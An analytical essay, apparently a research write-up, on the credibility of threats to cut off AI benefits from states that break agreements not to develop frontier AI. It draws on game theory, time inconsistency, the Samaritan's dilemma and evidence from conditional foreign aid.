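# Credibility of threats to withdraw AI benefits when withdrawal is costly to the provider

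## The bargain and the decision to cut off a defector

In several proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence, a leading state or company offers other states benefits such as access to its models, computing power or money. In return, those states agree not to develop their own frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. A precedent is the "Atoms for Peace" programme of the 1950s, under which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology while trying to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

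An exchange of this kind deters cheating only if the states that receive the benefit expect to lose it when they cheat. They have some reason to doubt that they will, because cutting a country off also hurts the supplier. The supplier loses sales, strains an alliance, and makes other customers worry that they could be cut off too. A government that has promised to stop supplying cheaters may therefore prefer to keep supplying a country it catches cheating.

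The provider is the state, coalition or firm that supplies the benefit, and the recipient is the state that gets it. Restraint means keeping the promise not to develop frontier AI. Defection means breaking that promise while the agreement is in force. Revocation, or a cutoff, means stopping a benefit in response to defection. The cost of revocation is everything the provider loses by stopping the benefit.

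### Four steps

The provider first offers benefits on the condition that the recipient shows restraint. The recipient then either shows restraint or defects. If it defects, the provider finds out and decides whether to revoke the benefits.

A great deal of work has gone into the third step. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. Much of it concerns detection. States would have to declare every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would also have to admit inspectors to data centres, track new chips from the factory onwards and protect whistleblowers.

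Suppose that all of this works and the provider learns of every defection quickly and with certainty. This assumption is generous, but it isolates the fourth step. If a provider already knows about a defection and still prefers to keep supplying, better inspection will not change its decision.

### What a provider can take back

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, sort the possible benefits into three groups: resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and a share of the money AI earns. A provider could add security help, from cyber-defence tools to a promise of military protection. A provider can withdraw some of these benefits much more fully than others.

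| Benefit | What the provider can stop | What the recipient keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Model access through an API (a channel for sending requests to a model on the provider's servers) | All further use, at any moment | Work already done with the model |
| Cloud computing | All further use, at any moment | Results already computed, including any model it has trained and copied out |
| Chips | Future shipments, spare parts and support | The chips themselves, unless the provider can disable them remotely |
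| Downloadable model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Future releases | A working copy, for good |
| Money | Future payments | Everything already paid |
| Security help | Intelligence feeds, joint operations, a pledge of protection | Training, and any defensive tools it can run alone |

Access through an API is the easiest benefit to revoke, and providers already restrict it by country. In January 2025, according to Dennis and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all left China, Russia, Iran and North Korea off the lists of countries they served. A provider can also stop short of a complete cutoff by slowing the service down, limiting the number of users or moving the recipient to an older model. Cloud computing offers much the same flexibility. Downloadable weights are the hardest to revoke, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

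Chips fall in between, because an export ban stops future shipments but chips already delivered keep working. Scher and colleagues put the useful life of an AI chip at a few years, so a ban on new sales would hurt the buyer only gradually. They are more cautious about chipmaking equipment, because a state could join the agreement, build its own supply chain and then leave. Under their draft, chip sales between members carry a presumption of approval, but equipment sales need the agreement of the treaty's governing council, which must first weigh the risk that the buyer will divert the equipment or leave the treaty.

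The provider can threaten to withhold only the part of any benefit that it has not yet handed over. A lump sum paid on signature gives the recipient a reason to sign but no reason to keep its word afterwards, while monthly payments of the same total value give it a reason to do both. A provider that cares about deterrence will therefore prefer to supply the benefit over time rather than all at once.

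Recipients prefer benefits that are hard to withdraw, and they have some reason to. Dennis and colleagues point out that a leading AI state could renege, leaving a country that had planned around the benefits more vulnerable than before. It could also wait until the country's economy and public services depend on its models, then threaten to cut access unless the country adopts some policy the provider wants. Because a provider that can cut off a defector can also use that power for blackmail, a recipient may demand benefits that are hard to withdraw, which are the least effective at deterring defection.

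### What the proposals leave open

The proposals contain little on whether a provider would actually withdraw benefits. Dennis and colleagues suggest tying benefits to participation in safety agreements, reasoning that a recipient that believes the offer may gain more from accepting it than from entering a risky and uncertain race. They also call for commitment and accountability mechanisms, but leave it to future talks to settle which assurances states and companies can give. They are mostly concerned with assurances that supply will continue. They note that few rich countries have met the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in foreign aid, so they expect recipients to be sceptical of new promises. They don't give comparable attention to the possibility that a provider will keep supplying a country that has broken its word.

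Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review the incentives researchers have proposed for joining an agreement: joint research, shared AI resources and technology, and trade. The trade proposal comes closest to a rule for revoking benefits. An international body would certify states that meet its standards, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. A state that lost its certificate would therefore lose markets. A partner that kept trading with it would risk its own certificate, which gives the partner a selfish reason to enforce the rule. The proposals for joint research and shared resources and technology give states a reason to sign but don't specify what happens to those benefits after a violation.

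The draft by Scher and colleagues is far more specific. It is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, governs the agreement. Other states get security and supervised access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while sales of chips to outsiders carry a presumption of denial.

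The draft requires operators to power off their hardware if inspectors cannot establish that it is staying within the rules, but it leaves the response to a proven violation to the council's discretion. The council "can" require the violator to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger measures. Each of these needs consensus, so Washington or Beijing could block the punishment of a friendly state or of itself. Members may also act alone, through trade restrictions and sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes, but the draft does not oblige them to. Cutting off a proven violator therefore depends on the council or individual members deciding to do so at the time.

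A state that leaves the agreement must give 12 months' notice and, in that time, surrender its large chip clusters or permanently disable them. As written, this is the most severe revocation in any of the proposals, but it depends on the cooperation of a government that has just decided to leave. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and cite North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions. They mention stronger measures, including chips with licences that lapse unless other parties renew them, but leave these out of the draft.

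Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, writes that the existing literature expects one of two responses to a violation. The first is the ordinary response of sanctions and perhaps a referral to the UN Security Council. In the second, the signatories hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can halt a violator by withholding theirs. Finke argues that without such keys, only minor material considerations would bind the great powers, and they would comply mainly to avoid damaging their reputations. If that is right, withdrawing benefits matters less between the United States and China than between either of them and a smaller state that cannot easily replace what it receives.

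### A credible threat in numbers

In game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, a threat is credible if the party making it would find it worthwhile to carry out when the time came. The provider's threat is therefore credible if, after a defection, the provider would rather cut off the defector than carry on supplying it. How forcefully the provider announces the threat and how much damage it would do don't affect its credibility.

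A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies in which every threat and promise would be worth carrying out when the time came. This condition applies even to threats that are never tested, so it rules out bluffs. The discount factor, δ, is the weight a player gives to the next period's payoff relative to this period's. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 next period counts as 9 now. The discount factor doesn't matter in a single round, but in a continuing relationship it determines how heavily a later loss counts against a gain now.

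The same example applies throughout. In each period, the benefit is worth 10 to the recipient and defection is worth 6. The recipient's restraint is worth 8 to the provider. Supplying the benefit earns the provider 3, after costs, in revenue and goodwill. The numbers are illustrative, chosen for easy arithmetic rather than estimated from a real agreement. Each cell of the table gives the recipient's payoff first and the provider's second.

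| | Provider supplies | Provider cuts off |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient restrains itself | 10, 11 | 0, 8 |
| Recipient defects | 16, 3 | 6, 0 |

If the bargain holds, the recipient gets its benefit (10), and the provider gets both restraint and its earnings (8 + 3 = 11). If the recipient defects and the provider keeps supplying it, the recipient gets the benefit plus the gain from defecting (10 + 6 = 16), while the provider gets only its earnings of 3. If the provider cuts off the recipient after it defects, the recipient still has the 6 from defecting and the provider gets nothing. If the provider cuts off a recipient that kept its promise, the recipient gets 0 and the provider gets the 8 from restraint.

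The threat is well worth making. A recipient certain of losing the benefit if it defected would get 10 from restraint and 6 from defection, so it would choose restraint. The provider would then get 11, its best result in the table, without having to revoke anything.

If the bargain lasts a single round and the recipient defects, the provider gets 3 by supplying and 0 by cutting off, so it supplies. If the recipient restrains itself, the provider gets 11 by supplying and 8 by cutting off, so it still supplies. Supplying is better by 3 in both cases because a cutoff comes too late to change what the recipient did. A recipient that can work this out will defect, since defecting yields 16 and restraint yields 10. The only subgame-perfect equilibrium of the single round is therefore that the recipient defects and the provider keeps supplying, with payoffs of 16 for the recipient and 3 for the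 provider.

Another pair of strategies looks stable. The recipient restrains itself, and the provider plans to supply a restrained recipient and cut off a defector. Neither side can gain by changing its own plan while the other's stays fixed, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium, which is the standard but weaker standard of stability. It meets that standard only because the recipient never defects, so the provider's bluff is never tested. An agreement could rest on such a threat for years and look sound until the first defection.

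Real recipients will seldom be sure either way. Let p be the chance, in the recipient's judgement, that the provider would respond to defection with revocation. Defection then brings 6 for certain and the benefit of 10 with probability 1 − p, which comes to 16 − 10p. Restraint brings 10. The recipient does at least as well by restraining itself when

10 ≥ 16 − 10p, that is, when p ≥ 0.6.

So the threat deters a recipient that puts the chance of revocation at 6/10 or more. At exactly 6/10 the recipient is indifferent, and the example assumes that it keeps its promise. In general, the threshold is the value of defection divided by the value of the benefit, so a larger benefit lowers it. If the benefit were worth 20, the recipient would need to expect only a 30 per cent chance of revocation. If defection is worth more than the benefit, even certain revocation does not deter.

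Irrevocable benefits also raise the threshold, because its denominator includes only the part of the benefit that the provider can still withdraw. If the recipient would keep a quarter of the value after a cutoff, for instance in chips already installed, the provider can withdraw only 7.5, and the required belief rises to 6/7.5, or 0.8. If the revocable part falls below 6, the threat fails whatever the recipient believes.

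Fear of an unprovoked cutoff also weakens the threat. Suppose the recipient sees a 20 per cent chance of losing the benefit even if it keeps its promise. Restraint is then worth 8 to it instead of 10, and p has to reach 0.8. If the recipient puts that chance above 40 per cent, restraint is worth less than the 6 it gets from defecting when cutoff is certain, and no threat can work. The provider therefore needs a reputation for cutting off defectors and no one else, because the recipient's choice depends on how much defecting raises its chance of being cut off.

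The table's most important simplification is that it treats the benefit and the defection as separate, although some benefits would help a defector. Computing power is the clearest example, since a recipient might use it to train a frontier model. If continued supply raised the value of defection from 6 to 8, the recipient would get 18 while supply lasted and 6 after a cutoff, and the threshold would rise to two-thirds. If supplying a defector also did the provider more than 3 worth of harm, cutting off supply would be the better choice even in a single round, and the threat would be credible without further support. The credibility problem is therefore worst for benefits such as cash or a narrow medical model, which earn the provider something and do little to speed up a forbidden project.

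A recipient that knows these payoffs and expects only one round will put the chance of revocation at zero, well below 0.6. A recipient will put it higher only if it suspects that the provider's real payoffs differ from those in the table, or expects the provider's choice today to affect later rounds.

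## Time inconsistency: why a threat worth making may not be worth carrying out

Before the recipient acts, the provider in the example decides what to announce. If the recipient defects, the provider then decides whether to do what it announced. Making a threat is worth 8 to the provider if the recipient believes it, but carrying it out leaves the provider 3 worse off. The provider's preferences are the same at both decisions, but by the second the recipient has already made its choice.

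In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) defines a threat as a declaration that one will do something one would plainly prefer not to do if the occasion arose. He suggests the word "warning" for a declaration that one will do something one would want to do anyway. A householder who says he will call the police on a trespasser is giving a warning, while one who says he will shoot is making a threat. Schelling argues that once a threat has failed to deter, it has no deterrent value left, and only an earlier commitment gives its maker a reason to carry it out.

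Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is best when announced but no longer best when someone has to carry it out. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that the problem arises in much of public policy. One of their examples is a flood plain where the government would rather nobody built houses. If people believed that the government would never pay for dams and levees there, they would build elsewhere. But once the houses are standing, protecting them is the better choice. People know this, so they build, and the army's engineers then build the levees. A recipient of AI benefits that defects because it expects the provider to keep supplying them is reasoning the same way.

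Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if each decision is the best available when it is made, taking past decisions as given and assuming that later ones will follow the same principle. In the single-round example, the consistent policy is to supply everyone, which earns the provider 3. Supplying only a restrained recipient would earn 11, but that policy is inconsistent. Using a two-period model, Kydland and Prescott show that the loss comes from leaving out the effect of the later policy on people's earlier choices, multiplied by the value of those choices. A policymaker who decides in the second period ignores this term because the earlier choices are already fixed. In an agreement meant to deter, the provider makes the threat solely to influence those earlier choices.

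Foreign aid has the same order of moves. The recipient government decides how far to reform, and the donor then decides how much to pay. *Incentives for Conditional Aid Effectiveness* (Candel-Sánchez, 2014) recounts that when Ghana broke the budget conditions of a World Bank loan in 1992, Ravi Kanbur, the Bank's representative there, came under pressure from several sides to release the next instalment anyway. Models of aid such as Jakob Svensson's attribute the reluctance to withhold aid to the donor's concern for the poor, but a donor can have other reasons. Candel-Sánchez (2014) suggests that the United States might go on paying Pakistan to keep its cooperation against terrorism. *On foreign aid effectiveness* (Candel-Sánchez, 2021) adds two more reasons, pressure to lend and politics inside the aid agency. Any of these could account for the provider's loss of 3 from a cutoff.

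### What a threat costs

When the provider makes the threat, its expected cost looks low. Baldwin (1971), in *The Power of Positive Sanctions*, takes up Schelling's point that promises tend to cost more when they succeed and threats when they fail, because a promised reward must be paid to everyone who complies, while a threat has to be carried out only against those who don't. If a believed threat cut the chance of defection to 5 per cent, the provider's expected cost of carrying it out would be 0.05 × 3, or 0.15 a period, for a restraint worth 8.

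Baldwin infers that large threats can cost less than small ones, because they are more likely to work and so less likely to need carrying out. He acknowledges that this assumes the size of a threat doesn't affect its credibility. That assumption is a poor one for a costly cutoff. Stopping every service usually costs the provider more than withholding the newest model, so the larger threat may deter less. Schelling makes a similar point about foreign aid. Ending aid altogether may hurt both sides so much that the recipient doesn't take the threat seriously, while a threat to reduce it slightly for each small misuse of funds is easier to believe. If the recipient doubts even that, a few early reductions may persuade it without much damage.

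### Reasons to cut off a defector anyway

Sometimes a cutoff benefits the provider even though it comes too late to prevent the defection, most simply because it saves money. The provider's 3 is a net figure, and it would be negative if the benefit cost more than it brought in. Such a provider would gladly stop supplying a defector, but it would also gladly stop supplying a recipient that had kept its word. Kydland and Prescott give the example of patents. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to withdraw the inventor's protection, but nobody would invest in research if they expected the government to do that. In a single round, then, a provider that makes money on the benefit can credibly promise to continue it but can't credibly threaten to withdraw it, and the reverse is true if it loses money.

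The official who makes the decision may also care little about the saving. Candel-Sánchez notes that when one body allocates aid and another pays it out, the second gives up little by spending money already committed. A seller of scarce chips is better placed to carry out its threat if other buyers are waiting, because it can sell them the defector's share and lose almost nothing.

Denying the defector something it needs is a better reason, because it applies only to defectors. Even a small contribution to a forbidden project can harm the provider by more than the 3 it earns from supply. If continued access to computing power raised the project's chance of success by 5 percentage points, and success would harm the provider by 100, the expected harm would be 5. Supplying a restrained recipient does no such harm, so the promise to keep supplying it and the threat to cut off a defector are both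 believable. In Schelling's terms, the threat has become a warning. This works only while the project still needs the input and cannot easily get it elsewhere.

A cutoff may also deter other recipients. It may bring the defector back to restraint too, which is different from deterring defection in the first place. Schelling observes that making someone stop usually means punishing them until they do. Baldwin prefers to call the offer to end the punishment a promise. This provider can easily keep that promise, since resuming supply earns it 3 a period.

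### How likely success has to be

Suppose the provider cuts off the defector for one period and then resumes supply whatever happens. The cutoff costs 3. With probability q, the recipient returns to restraint in the next period and keeps to it for good. Restraint is worth 8 a period, so with δ = 0.9 its value today is

8 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 8 × 9 = 72.

The cutoff is worthwhile when 72q > 3, or when q is above about 4 per cent. A provider in a long relationship should therefore be willing to try a short cutoff even if it expects the cutoff to fail. The cutoff might also succeed, since the recipient presumably defected because it put the chance of revocation below 0.6, and seeing a real cutoff may change its mind.

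The assumption that the recipient would show restraint for good is generous. If the recipient did so for only one period before defecting again, the gain would be 8 × 0.9 = 7.2, and q would have to exceed 42 per cent.

The sums also change if the recipient can hold out. Suppose the cutoff must last ten periods before there is any chance of success. Its cost is then

3 × (1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9⁹) = 3 × 6.51 ≈ 19.5,

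and the value of permanent restraint, which now starts ten periods later, is

8 × (0.9¹⁰ + 0.9¹¹ + …) = 8 × 3.49 ≈ 27.9.

The cutoff is worthwhile only if q exceeds 19.5/27.9, or about 70 per cent. The longer the cutoff lasts, the more earnings the provider loses and the later it recovers the restraint it hopes for. If the cutoff had to last 13 periods, it would not be worthwhile even if success were guaranteed.

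### Defectors that cannot turn back or can afford to wait

When a defection is irreversible, q is zero and this reason for a cutoff disappears. A government halfway through building a forbidden data centre can still stop, but once it has trained a frontier model and copied the weights, it can only offer not to train the next one. If that lesser restraint were worth 2 a period instead of 8, a one-period cutoff would need a 17 per cent chance of success to be worthwhile, since 3/(2 × 9) is about 0.17. If the government had nothing left to refrain from, success would be worth nothing and could not justify a cutoff.

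Early detection therefore adds more to credibility than it first seemed to, because inspectors may find the project while the provider still has something to gain from stopping it. Tracking chips and declaring large clusters, as Scher and colleagues propose, would help. The recipient, by contrast, has an incentive to pass the point of no return quickly. Schelling says that the best defence against a threat is to carry out the act before anyone makes the threat. He adds that a person facing an all-or-nothing punishment can proceed in small steps, none dramatic enough to provoke it.

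Waiting is the recipient's other option. Suppose that it also has a discount factor of 0.9. It gets 6 a period during a cutoff, 10 if it returns to restraint and 16 if the provider gives in and supplies it while it continues to defect. Averaged over all periods with the discount applied, holding out for k periods until the provider gives in beats returning to restraint at once when

6 × (1 − 0.9ᵏ) + 16 × 0.9ᵏ > 10, that is, when 0.9ᵏ > 0.4.

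This holds for up to eight periods. A recipient that expects the provider to give in by then will wait. If it expects the cutoff to last as long as its defection, it will return to restraint immediately, because 10 is more than 6.

Stockpiles let the recipient hold out longer. If chips already installed preserve a quarter of the benefit, the recipient gets 8.5 a period during the cutoff and can profitably hold out for up to 15 periods. The provider would not begin a cutoff that it expected to need more than 12 periods, even if it were certain to win in the end. The recipient can therefore outlast this provider, and if both sides know that, the provider has little reason to start.

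### Would a far-sighted provider have this problem?

Short-sightedness seems to explain part of this inconsistency. A provider that cares more about the future has more reason to accept a small loss now to restore a valuable agreement. The table gives the minimum chance of success that makes a cutoff worthwhile for providers with two different discount factors.

| Length of cutoff | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 |
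|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 4% | 0.4% |
| 5 periods | 26% | 2% |
| 10 periods | 70% | 4% |
| 13 periods | Never pays | 5% |

A ten-period cutoff is about as easy for the more patient provider to justify as a one-period cutoff is for the less patient one. If defection is reversible and the relationship will last, patience makes the threat much more credible.

Patience does not help a provider facing an irreversible defection, because withdrawing the benefits has no chance of success however much the provider values the future. Kydland and Prescott do not attribute the problem to myopia, since their policymaker takes the whole future into account and still chooses badly. The problem arises because nothing makes later policymakers consider how expectations of their decisions affect what people do today. With an AI agreement, the government that announces the threat benefits from the deterrence,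 and a later government may have to bear the losses from the cutoff.

A far-sighted government may also have good reason to discount heavily, because frontier AI is changing quickly and the agreement may not matter by the next period. If the government sees a one-in-three chance each period that events will make the agreement irrelevant, δ can be no higher than about 0.67. Even a one-period cutoff is then worth carrying out only if it has at least a 19 per cent chance of success, and one lasting more than three periods is never worth it.

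A provider that foresees its later reluctance has a reason to limit its own choices in advance. Schelling's remedies all change either what the threatener would lose by backing down or who makes the decision. The provider can stake its reputation, sign a contract with a third party, or hand the matter to an agent who is rewarded for carrying out the threat and doesn't bear the costs. Schelling also advises leaving as little room for judgement as possible, because after a defection both sides will look for a reason to avoid the punishment. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is weak by that standard, since it lets its council decide what to do about each violation.

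Kydland and Prescott suggested that Congress legislate economic policy rules that take effect only after two years, which would make it almost impossible to adjust policy to the needs of the moment. If a cutoff rule worked this way, a government that wanted to spare a defector could repeal the rule, but the repeal would take effect too late to prevent the cutoff. Kydland and Prescott would allow quicker changes in emergencies, and a provider would probably want the same freedom. A recipient planning to defect would then have to judge how easily the provider could call the loss of a major customer or ally an emergency.

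## The Samaritan's dilemma: when a cutoff hurts people the provider wants to help

So far, the provider has lost 3 in revenue and goodwill from a cutoff. But some AI benefits would reach people the provider doesn't want to harm, such as patients whose hospital uses its models to read scans. If the provider cares about those people, the harm to them adds to its loss when it punishes their government. The economist James Buchanan described this problem in a 1975 essay on charity, "The Samaritan's Dilemma", named after the biblical traveller who helps an injured stranger.

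### Buchanan's two helpers

In Buchanan's model, a helper decides whether to give and a beneficiary decides how hard to work. Each ranks the four possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). Sescon's *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma* reproduces the matrix for the version Buchanan called active, with the helper's ranking first in each cell.

| | Beneficiary works more | Beneficiary works less |
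|---|---|---|
| Helper gives | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Helper refuses | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

This helper prefers to give whether the beneficiary works (4 rather than 2) or not (3 rather than 1). The beneficiary can therefore count on the gift and works less. If the helper could commit to giving only to a beneficiary who works, the beneficiary would get 3 by working and 1 by not working, so it would work, and the helper would get its best outcome, 4. Refusing unconditionally would also make the beneficiary work, but the helper would get only 2, less than the 3 it gets by giving to a beneficiary who doesn't work.

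The AI provider has the same preference, because it is better off by 3 if it supplies the benefits, whether or not the recipient defects. But unlike Buchanan's beneficiary, who has to work if he gets no charity, a state that gets no AI benefits has no reason to show restraint. The provider therefore depends even more on making the benefits conditional.

In Buchanan's passive version, the helper wants to give only when the beneficiary works less. Two outcomes are stable. Either the beneficiary works and gets no help, or it works less and the helper gives. The helper needs to withhold help only until the beneficiary has started work, because after that the helper no longer wants to give. One example is a government that might send flood forecasts to a neighbour whose weather service has collapsed. A provider under an AI agreement is closer to the active helper, since it already supplies the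 recipient and wants to continue.

Neither version depends on the provider being kind. *Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* points out that Buchanan assumed nothing about the helper's motives, and argues that altruism alone cannot explain the dilemma because the helper must also dislike giving to someone who does not reciprocate. An essay in ProMarket explains that a helper who only wanted the beneficiary to be better off would not mind being exploited. The provider does mind, because it loses a restraint worth 8. A purely commercial provider can therefore face the dilemma too, but altruism makes it worse. *Altruism and Strategic Courage* finds that more altruistic helpers are less likely to show the "strategic courage" Buchanan wanted, which is the willingness to bear the pain of refusing now to get better behaviour later.

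Sescon argues that the dilemma arises only when help replaces the beneficiary's own effort. A farming family given more food than it needs may work less, while one given a tractor and training may work more. Access to a frontier model could similarly encourage restraint, because a government that can already use the best model gains less from building its own. If supply reduced the value of defection from 6 to 4, a defector would get 14 while supplied and 6 after a cutoff. It would then be deterred if it believed the chance of revocation was at least 50 per cent, instead of 60 per cent.

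### Svensson's model of foreign aid

Economists have studied the dilemma most closely in foreign aid. *When is Foreign Aid Policy Credible?* (Svensson 1997, final version 2000) showed that the standard aid contract is not time-consistent. *Samaritan's Dilemma, Time-Inconsistency and Foreign Aid* (Kumar 2014) describes a donor that wants to reduce poverty and gives budget support to two countries, each with rich and poor inhabitants. Each government decides how much of its own money to spend on its poor.

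The donor announces its aid policy, the governments choose their spending, and then the donor pays. If a government has neglected its poor, its people are needier by then, so a dollar of aid relieves more poverty there. Cutting that government off would hurt the people the donor set out to help, so the donor pays it more instead. The governments foresee this and spend less on their poor. The more the donor dislikes poverty, the more they can cut back. Svensson's remedies include handing the decision to an agency that cares less about poverty than the donor does.

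Svensson (2006), in *The institutional economics of foreign aid*, describes the effect on recipients as an implicit tax on helping the poor. A simpler model by Pedersen, which Kumar reviews, shows how large the tax can be. Suppose the recipient country has an income of 100 and the donor has 80, and the recipient's government gives the welfare of the poor half the weight it gives that of the elite. With Kumar's other parameter values, the government would leave the poor with 20 and the elite with 80 without aid.

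The donor in this model cares about the foreign poor as much as about its own people, so it gives aid until both consume the same amount. For every unit the government lets the poor consume, it also loses a unit of aid, which doubles what it gives up to help them. The government therefore cuts the poor's consumption to 10, half of what they would have had without aid. The donor gives 70 of its 80, and the elite ends up with 160. No real donor is this generous, so the numbers exaggerate the effect, but a government can profit from the distress of its own people if a donor is sure to respond.

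Breaking an AI agreement does not automatically make a state needier, but a state planning to break one can first increase the harm a cutoff would do. For example, it could route emergency calls through the provider's models and stop maintaining the older system. Dennis and colleagues worried that such dependence would let a provider blackmail a recipient. If the provider cares about the recipient's public, dependence also gives the recipient leverage over the provider.

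Kumar considers whether a long relationship solves the problem, since a donor might accept some suffering now to prevent neglect later. If both sides know when the relationship will end, the donor has no reason to punish in the last period, so the threat fails in every earlier period too. If they expect it to continue indefinitely, the threat can work only if the recipient will always need aid, but aid is supposed to end that need. An AI agreement avoids this contradiction because it doesn't aim to make the recipient independent of the provider's models.

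### What sympathy does to the provider's sums

Suppose the provider gives a weight of 0.3 to the recipient's loss of 10. A cutoff then lowers the provider's payoff by 6 a period, with 3 from sympathy (0.3 × 10) and 3 from lost earnings. This calculation assumes that the provider cares about the people who lose the benefit but gives no weight to what their government gains from the forbidden project.

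Doubling the cost doubles the chance of success needed to make a cutoff worthwhile. With δ = 0.9, a one-period cutoff now needs an 8 per cent chance of restoring restraint for good, up from 4 per cent, and a five-period cutoff needs 52 per cent, up from 26. A ten-period cutoff, which previously needed a 70 per cent chance, is no longer worthwhile even if success is certain. The longest cutoff the provider would start falls from 12 periods to eight, and at eight it would have to be 99 per cent sure of success. The recipient would also hold out for eight periods, so the sympathetic provider can no longer outlast it, as a commercial provider could.

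Sympathy can also make an otherwise credible threat no longer credible. The expected harm of 5 from giving a forbidden project computing power outweighed the provider's loss of 3 from stopping supply, but it doesn't outweigh the loss of 6 once sympathy is included.

On the other hand, a sympathetic provider is a more dependable supplier. It now gains 6 instead of 3 by supplying a restrained recipient rather than cutting it off. The recipient therefore has less reason to fear an unprovoked cutoff, and that fear would weaken deterrence.

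### What happened to conditional loans

The closest real test comes from structural adjustment programmes, in which lenders such as the World Bank offer governments money in return for economic reforms. Svensson (2003), in *Why Conditional Aid Does Not Work*, analysed about 200 of them. He found no correlation between whether a government carried out the reforms and the share of the committed money that lenders paid out while the reforms were due, so governments that broke their agreements could expect about as large a share as governments that kept them.

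This design suits the question well because it covers what lenders did after they had set conditions and governments had responded. It doesn't show why lenders kept paying, and Svensson later called the evidence preliminary.

Other researchers have studied whether the conditions changed what governments did. Berlinschi (2014) knew of no empirical study that had found a significant positive effect on reform. Easterly found that extreme economic distortions in developing countries did not become rarer as adjustment loans accumulated. Killick and colleagues, and later Dijkstra, concluded that governments met only the conditions that suited them. According to Dollar and Svensson, governments completed about two-thirds of the World Bank's adjustment programmes between 1980 and 1995, and success depended only on domestic political forces.

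These results are weaker evidence about credibility than the payment data, because a government that ignores a condition may expect the money anyway, or it may simply prefer losing the loan to making the reform.

Donors have known about the problem for decades. In the late 1990s, the European Commission began reforming its adjustment aid to tie payments to results. Adam and colleagues found in a 2004 review, cited in Svensson (2006), that the Commission still did not rely on measures of progress towards the final goals.

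### Compassion, budgets and allies

Svensson's explanation for the 2003 result was that the officials who release aid give up little by paying out money already committed, so this record is not proof of the Samaritan's dilemma. Spending the budget can also become a goal in itself. Svensson (2006) reports that at Sida, the Swedish aid agency, many country departments paid out as much as 40 per cent of the year's money in the last two months of the budget cycle. Only 2 per cent of the staff interviewed said that promotion depended on how well someone's past projects had performed. A former chief economist of the agency wrote that unspent money could lead to a smaller allocation the next year. Monkam, in *International donor agencies' incentive structures and foreign aid effectiveness*, calls the resulting pressure to spend the "Money-Moving Syndrome".

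Donors may also want something other than poverty relief, such as an ally's cooperation. Svensson cites two studies which found that almost half of the aid from rich countries was given without regard to poverty. Companies and consultants that supply aid projects also lobby for those projects, and unlike the poor abroad, they can influence politicians in the donor country.

Some donors didn't know what was happening. A survey of 250 Ugandan primary schools found that between 1991 and 1995 only 13 per cent of a government grant, largely funded by donors, reached the schools. The World Bank had judged from central accounts that the programme was working. When a donor keeps paying because it hasn't detected a violation, the payments are little evidence of whether it would have punished a violation it knew about.

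Compassion, budget pressure and strategic interest explain the absence of a link between reform and payment equally well. Distinguishing them would require comparing recipients. A compassionate donor should be most lenient where a cutoff would hurt the most poor people, and a strategic donor where the government is a useful ally. An official with a budget to spend should be lenient everywhere, especially near the end of the year. In Svensson's 1997 paper, countries with worse fiscal difficulties received more aid. This is some evidence for compassion, but it is not conclusive because strategic donors might also rescue an ally in trouble.

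How strongly each of these pressures applies to an AI agreement would depend on what the provider offers. A state that pays recipients from a fixed annual budget could, like Sida, be under pressure to spend the money by the end of the year. A state that offers access to models would not have that pressure, so sympathy and strategic interest would probably matter more.

Svensson proposed committing money to a group of countries and dividing it according to their relative performance. This changes the budget incentive, and if the money withheld from one country goes to another whose people need it as much, the donor's sympathy also no longer favours the country that broke its word. In the AI example, a provider with limited computing power could give a defector's share of medical computing to hospitals elsewhere, which would offset the 3 it loses in sympathy. The offset disappears if computing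 power is plentiful and the other hospitals already have all they need. Svensson also acknowledged that recipients might collude and that aid managers might resist losing their discretion.

### When weak commitment is enough

Conditions can be useful even when they are poorly enforced. Federico (2001), in *Samaritans, Rotten Kids and Policy Conditionality*, modelled a donor torn between using aid to induce reform and using it to help poor countries. He found that conditionality can survive even if the donor has little power to commit itself, and that it can remove the inefficiency that arises without conditions.

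In the AI example, a limited commitment might be enough. Suppose the provider has made a public pledge and would lose 4 by breaking it. It still won't carry out a full cutoff, because it would lose 6 by doing so. But if the benefit can be divided evenly, the provider loses only 3.6 by withdrawing 60 per cent of it. The recipient then loses 6, which is all that it gains by defecting. That smaller cut is just large enough to deter, and a pledge to make it is credible. If the provider would lose less than 3.6 by breaking its pledge, no credible cut would be large enough. Without sympathy, this threshold would be only 1.8.

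Federico's result requires the donor to have some commitment power. A provider with none still faces Buchanan's active dilemma. Federico's basic model leaves out competition among several recipients and information that one side hides from the other, but he covers both in extensions.

Federico also found that, even where conditions work, the recipients that get more aid may reform less. Studies that compare the amount of aid with the quality of policy across countries could therefore make conditionality look useless when it is changing behaviour. This problem affects Svensson's 2003 finding less because he measured the share of promised money that lenders paid, which does not depend on how much each country was promised.

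### Hospitals, schools and disaster warnings

Suppose a recipient uses the provider's models to triage patients, tutor schoolchildren and forecast floods, and also in its industry and ministries. The provider could announce that a cutoff will never apply to some of these uses. An exemption would make a cutoff easier for the provider to carry out, but it would also leave the recipient with less to lose.

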